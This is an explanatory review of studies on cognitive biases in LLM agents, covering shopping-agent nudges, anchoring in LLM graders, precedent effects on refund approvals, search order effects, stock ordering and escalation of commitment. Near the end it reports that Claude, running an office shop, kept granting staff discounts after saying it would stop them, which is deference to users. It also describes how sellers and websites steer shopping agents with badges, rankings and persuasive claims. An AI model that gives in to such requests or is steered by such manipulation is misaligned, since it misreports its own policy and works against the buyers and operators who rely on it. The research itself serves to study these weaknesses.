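In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026), Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes agents harder to steer. The agents used a website as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either turned off or set to high.

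Each agent bought six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products for each. For some agents, the shop had already selected one product, and for others, it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so an agent that ignored it would choose the favoured product half the time.

| Nudge | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
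|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, but the effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time (about chance) instead of 84%, and GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99% of the time instead of 91%.

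Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work instead of making agents more robust. But following a satisfaction label was reasonable, because the label is evidence about quality and the user had not stated any preferences. The agents could not check whether the label was true. Reasoning therefore puts the buyer at risk mainly when the label is false or distracts from something the buyer cares about more.

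An instruction can work better than reasoning if it changes what the agent should value. When the ABxLab prompt said that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of the expert recommendations nearly disappeared. However, mentioning one preference tended to override everything else. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, telling agents to "ignore position" had little effect on the order bias.

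The buyer is also unlikely to notice, because someone who sees only the purchase doesn't know what the agent would have chosen if the listings had been in another order. A manager who reviews one shortlist at a time has the same problem.

### Profit without an agreement

Sellers and websites can exploit the same bias without cooperating. Affonso modelled this in January 2026 with six sellers, one website, and a shopping agent that follows a formula instead of running on a real language model. The agent gives each product a score:

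score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses from biases

The chance of choosing a product is proportional to e raised to its score. First place in the list adds 1.30 to the score, a badge adds 1.20, and each of three levels of embellishment in the description adds at most 0.50. Sellers choose how much to embellish and how much to bid for a good position. The website chooses how much bids affect the ranking and which product gets a badge. The sellers and the website adjust their choices by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating.

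Buyers' welfare is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averages 0.303 when the website ranks by quality and sellers do not embellish or bid.

| Who adapts | Change in buyers' welfare |
|---|---|
| Website only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, so the remaining 19.7 points come from their interaction. Embellishment by sellers alone helps buyers, because sellers of better products earn more per sale and can afford more embellishment, and the website still puts those products first. When the website ranks by bids, sellers of worse products can buy the positions where embellishment works best. Affonso argues that competition law could miss this harm, because enforcement usually requires evidence of coordination and there is none here.

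The result depends heavily on the agent's weights. With the published values, the best product scores only about 0.05 more than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place in the ranking adds 1.30. An agent with the same weights but no biases would choose almost at random and give buyers a welfare of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get when both the website and the sellers exploit the biased agent. In this model, the bias helps buyers as long as the ranking is honest, because it leads the agent to the best product.

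The 37% loss is therefore not an estimate of what real buyers would lose. Affonso took the position effects partly from the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row much less than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Affonso's model better supports the narrower claim that the website's ranking determines whether sellers' tactics harm buyers. Sellers' adaptation helped buyers when bids had a weight of two thirds or less in the ranking, and cut buyers' welfare by 69% when the ranking used only bids. Affonso did not test any weight in between, so the weight at which harm begins is unknown.

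### Changing models, true claims and tests by buyers

An exploit may stop working when a model is updated. Allouah and colleagues report that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had paid for a place at the bottom would have lost the advantage. But sellers can test a new model as easily as anyone else. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine persuasive sentences by price-equivalent and retested the best one, which beat the average of the nine by 13.3 points.

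All the shops in these experiments were simulated, and most choices involved only two products. A real agent might read reviews, compare several websites or ask the buyer what matters. These steps could weaken a nudge, but a popularity claim repeated on several websites might become more convincing. The price-equivalents come from only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so their exact values are uncertain. GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the sentence about 10,000 customers ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs of headphones.

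Some of the persuasive sentences are useful information if they are true. GPT-4o would pay 19.8% more for headphones "recommended by audio experts" but only 1.9% more for a coffee machine with the same claim, and a sensible buyer would also give the claim more weight for headphones. The clearest bias in the audit is the response to "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", because the rival's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" states the same fact. Llama-3.3-70B treated the two as equal, while GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the product with the first. Rules against false advertising can deal with an invented sales figure but not with this difference, since both sentences are true.

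Like employers testing a screening model, buyers can also test an agent before they use it by changing the order of the listings and removing the badges. The software could put product facts into a standard table before the agent reads them, as FrameBench-HPS did for probabilities with a standard sentence. Shuffling the listings would stop a website from selling first place, but it would also discard any information about quality in an honest ranking. If an agent judges quality as poorly as the one in Affonso's model, shuffling would hurt buyers more than the bias does.

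## Bias in agents that act over many steps

Some agents make a long series of decisions without a person involved at each step, and the output of one step becomes an input to the next. For example, an agent that orders stock reads its last forecast, and one that handles refunds reads its past decisions. An early error can fade, persist or spread to other cases, depending on how much independent evidence the agent receives later.

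### How fast an early error fades

Suppose a shop sells 50 batteries a week, and the agent that orders its stock starts with an estimate of 100 because a supplier mentioned that number. Each week the agent combines its previous estimate with new evidence:

new estimate = w × previous estimate + (1 − w) × new evidence

If the evidence is accurate and w is 0.4, the next estimate is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The following two are 58 and 53.2.

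Now suppose that half of the "new" evidence is a sales projection that another program calculated from the agent's last estimate. The agent treats the projection as independent, so the last estimate really has a weight of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The estimates then run 85, 74.5 and 67.2. With no new evidence at all, the estimate stays at 100 however often the agent reconsiders it. In general,

error after n steps = wⁿ × first error

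With a weight of 0.4, the estimate comes within one battery of the true value after 5 weeks, and with 0.7 it takes 11 weeks. Including the first order, the shop buys about 83 batteries too many in total with a weight of 0.4 and about 167 with 0.7.

An agent can reasonably give its previous estimate some weight, because weekly sales vary and an agent that ignored its last estimate would overreact to random changes. The mistake is counting the projection as new evidence when it has the same origin as the estimate. A person who approved each order might notice this.

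### Graders that see an earlier score

Some companies have one model grade another's writing and send the work back for revision until it passes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader stays independent when it can see an earlier score. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark and never changed the text.

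Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, which cut the share by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. In a real revision loop, only failed work comes back, so the earlier score is always low and always pushes toward another failure.

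The graders could not know that these scores were random, and a real low score would be evidence about the text. It is also unclear how much of the shift is anchoring on the number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The model was probably reacting to being told that the text had failed before. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

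The same team also took 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with content rules. An older model had classified about half of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without the older model's labels, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. When the researchers attached false labels to the messages that the older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. A company that uses a second model to check the first therefore loses about half of the corrections if the second model sees the first one's answer.

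An instruction to disregard earlier judgments removed the average loss of accuracy on the falsely labelled messages. It did not help on the summary, where step-by-step reasoning increased the shift from 0.43 points to 0.63. The safest remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

Agents must also decide whose output to rely on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. The better source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each source was better in half of the trials. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time, although they rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly. The models in this main test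 date from 2024 or earlier. In the battery example, such a preference would lead the agent to give the other program's projection even more weight.

### Past decisions as precedents

A system that decides refunds or insurance claims can look up similar past cases and show them to the model. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a past case's facts from the effect of its recorded decision. In one example, a customer asks the online shop Steam to refund a game after an update removed its advertised online mode. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees a refund only below two hours and leaves other requests to discretion.

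DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided a refund request six times with the records of three similar past cases available. It never approved the refund when the records showed denials, but it approved it all six times when the researchers changed those records to approvals.

They repeated the test on 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek under nine public policies. With no past cases, the model approved 55.1% of the time. With three past cases, its approval rate depended on both the records and the facts:

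| Decision on record | Past cases whose facts support approval | Past cases whose facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the records from denied to approved raised the approval rate by about 42 points on average. But with no decisions on record, the rate was 26 points lower when the past customers had good cases than when they had bad ones. One explanation is contrast, since a customer who played for three hours looks worse beside three who played for less than two. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the two effects were 33 and 21 points.

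The contrast with good past cases could be useful if it revealed a real weakness in the request. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policies. Good past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on requests these people would approve and by 23.3 points on requests they would deny, so the effect was not simply a correction toward the right answer.

Following the recorded decisions is partly reasonable, because companies show past cases to keep decisions consistent. Yet even correct records made DeepSeek stricter. Its approval rate fell from 55.1% without past cases to 44.1% with good cases that had succeeded and 28.7% with bad cases that had failed.

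Errors in the record are the greater danger. If an agent stores its own decisions, one mistaken approval makes the next similar request more likely to succeed, and that decision is stored too. Yao and colleagues tested how errors in a store affect new decisions, though they did not run such a loop. When a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong at random, new decisions shifted by a net 15.7 points in the direction of the errors. Having a model decide each stored case again before showing it cut this shift by an estimated 31 to 50%, although the data are also consistent with no reduction.

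The spread would probably be limited to near-identical requests. When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the records fell from 43 points to 9.

### The first result and the longest list

An agent that searches for information chooses its own evidence, so an early impression can determine what it reads later. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool, a small collection of short documents, and questions about invented facts. The first page of results always included one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The researchers swapped the positions of these two documents.

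Putting the wrong document first made agents more likely to adopt the wrong answer in nine of the ten models, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to support a conclusion. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, with nothing to search, only one model showed a clear order effect. A test with a single prompt can therefore miss a bias that appears when the same model has to search. The comparison is not exact, because agents with only three tool calls also had less to read.

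When Claude Opus 5 saw the wrong document first, it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. An instruction to read more would therefore help Claude Opus 5 more than MiniMax M2.5.

Xiao and Yu also started some searches with a wrong hypothesis from the user. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and its searches were 55.5 points less likely to return any evidence against the hypothesis. This resembles the battery example with a weight of 0.7, because what the agent finds depends partly on what it already assumes. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost no accuracy.

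Long lists create a related problem for agents that choose among many tools, documents or medical codes. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the one correct answer from lists of 5 to 160 options. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' choices became more concentrated near the top. Models were less likely to switch from an early favourite to a correct answer that came late in a long list. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text to a short list did not produce the same steady decline, so prompt length alone can't explain the drop.

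Two remedies each raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points when it chose from 160 options. In one, the model picks a winner from each of several small groups and then chooses among the winners. The other repeats the choice with the list in different orders and combines the answers. Both need extra calls to the model. Most of the tests used small or medium-sized open models, but a strong commercial model also became less accurate as the list grew.

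### Repeated choices and stock orders

An agent that gets feedback can correct a bad start if it tries something else. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a 100-round game. In each round, the model visited Planet X or Planet Y to look for gold, then read the results of all its earlier visits.

When both planets had gold 25% of the time, people in an earlier study visited them about equally often. The models nearly always began with X and then tended to stay with one planet. With randomness at its lowest setting, they made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90 to 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of visits that found no gold. At another setting, DeepSeek's visits were evenly split on average, but only because it settled on X in some games and Y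 in others.

This did not hurt the models' results, because the planets were equally good. In a second version X had gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, and at the same low setting the models came within about three finds of the 75 that a player could expect from always choosing X. Their habit of starting with X helped them here, but it would hurt them if Y were better, a case Wang and colleagues did not test. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to reason about whether to explore.

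In stock ordering the errors do cost money. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had three older models order a product for 15 rounds, with feedback on demand and profit after each. The product sold for 12 francs, unsold units were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300. The best order is the quantity that demand stays at or below with probability

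(price − cost) / price

At a cost of 3 francs this is 0.75, so the best order is 225. At 9 francs it is 0.25, so the best order is 75.

| Who ordered | Average order, cost 3 (best 225) | Average order, cost 9 (best 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, earlier study | 177 | 134 |

People's orders were too close to the average demand of 150, which researchers explain as anchoring on the average. The models made the same kind of error but adjusted their orders even less to the cost. GPT-4's order hardly changed when the cost tripled. With the cheap product, its average order would earn about 96% of the best possible expected profit. With the expensive one, it would lose about 89 francs a round, while the best order would earn about 113 and the average human order about 43.

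Anchoring on the average would pull orders toward 150 but not past it, so it cannot fully explain an order of 175. Each run included both costs, and Liu and colleagues report that the cost a model saw first influenced its later orders. They also report that the models adjusted to the latest demand more than people did, and that errors persisted even when the prompt gave the formula for the best order. Their description of GPT-4o as nearly optimal holds for only one of the three demand patterns they tested, the one in which high demand was rare. All three models are several generations old.

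### Staying with a failing project

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic business case to test it on OpenAI's o4-mini. A company invests in one of two divisions, the division does badly, and five years later there is more money to divide. The experiments changed the model's role:

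| Role of the model | Result after the division had done badly |
|---|---|
| Executive who made the first investment | Gave it $4.65M of $20M on average |
| New executive who inherited the investment | Gave it $5.18M of $20M on average |
| Adviser to a vice president who wants to reinvest in it | Supported the plan in 0% of cases |
| Vice president who decides after talking to a model assistant | Escalated in 46.2% of cases |
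| Two models deciding as equals | Escalated in 99.2% of cases |
| Long-serving executive with a personal stake in the division | Gave it 69% of $50M on average |

People in the original experiment gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves. Working alone, o4-mini did the opposite. When it had made the first investment itself, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

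The results for pairs of models are striking but hard to interpret. The models talked for three rounds, so each could treat the other's agreement as new evidence, as in the battery example. But Barkett and colleagues do not define escalation clearly, and their average investment shares for the two kinds of pair, 46.2% and 99.2%, cannot combine to the overall average they report, 48.7%.

In the experiment with a personal stake, the executive has championed the division for two decades, owns stock options tied to it, and faces a divorce and college fees, so investing in the division may serve the character's own interests. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with the same story without these pressures, so they cannot show which detail caused the result or how much of it is due to past investment.

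Bose's experiments found no sunk-cost effect in cases that spelled out the project's poor prospects. This conflicts less with the findings above than it seems to, because Bose asked for one decision from a model with no history, and o4-mini also dropped the failing division when it decided alone. Escalation appeared only after models talked with each other or when a model played a character with reasons to invest. Bose also cites research by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

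A yes-or-no answer can hide a small effect, however. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a sunk-cost test of a decision model called Jev. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 answers, but mentioning past spending raised the average probability it assigned to investing from 1% to between 6 and 7%. In an edited version of the task, the average probability rose from 0 to about 9%. The increase matters if software samples each decision from these probabilities. At 7%, ten separate reviews of a project would produce at least one further investment about half the time, compared with 10% of the time at 1%.

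The best evidence on how an agent's own history affects it comes from Xiao and Yu. They inserted ten steps of fruitless searching into an agent's record and compared it with a neutral record of the same length. The fruitless record made agents less likely to find a more productive line of search, by 64 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 17 for GLM-5 and 15 for Opus 5. The gap was 8 points or less in the other six models tested. Describing the work as someone else's made no detectable difference, whereas explanations of the sunk-cost effect in people often stress personal responsibility. The agents may just have continued the pattern in the record.

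Models also differ in how long they pursue a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that, in a task psychologists designed to study persistence, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, while other models were far more or far less so.

### Evidence from deployed agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. The companies in the investment case are fictional, the searchable documents are typically 17 or 18 words long, and a program generated the demand for the 15 rounds of stock orders. The refund requests are also made up, although the policies are real. The messages used by Kapetanovic and colleagues are the closest to real use, since they came from a working system and people had labelled them, but the researchers judged them again in an experiment and did not observe the system making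 decisions over time.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude, while running its office shop for a month, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, announced that it would end the discounts, and resumed them within days. Anthropic suggested that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. This behavior resembles deference to the user, but observing one shop without a comparison is not enough to distinguish a systematic bias from poor planning or forgetting.

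A company could get better evidence from its own agents at little cost. It could withhold an agent's previous estimate, score or decision in a random half of cases. Comparing the two halves would show how much the agent's past output influences its next decision. For an agent that orders stock, the company could also compare both sets of orders with actual sales to see whether remembering the last estimate made the orders better or worse.
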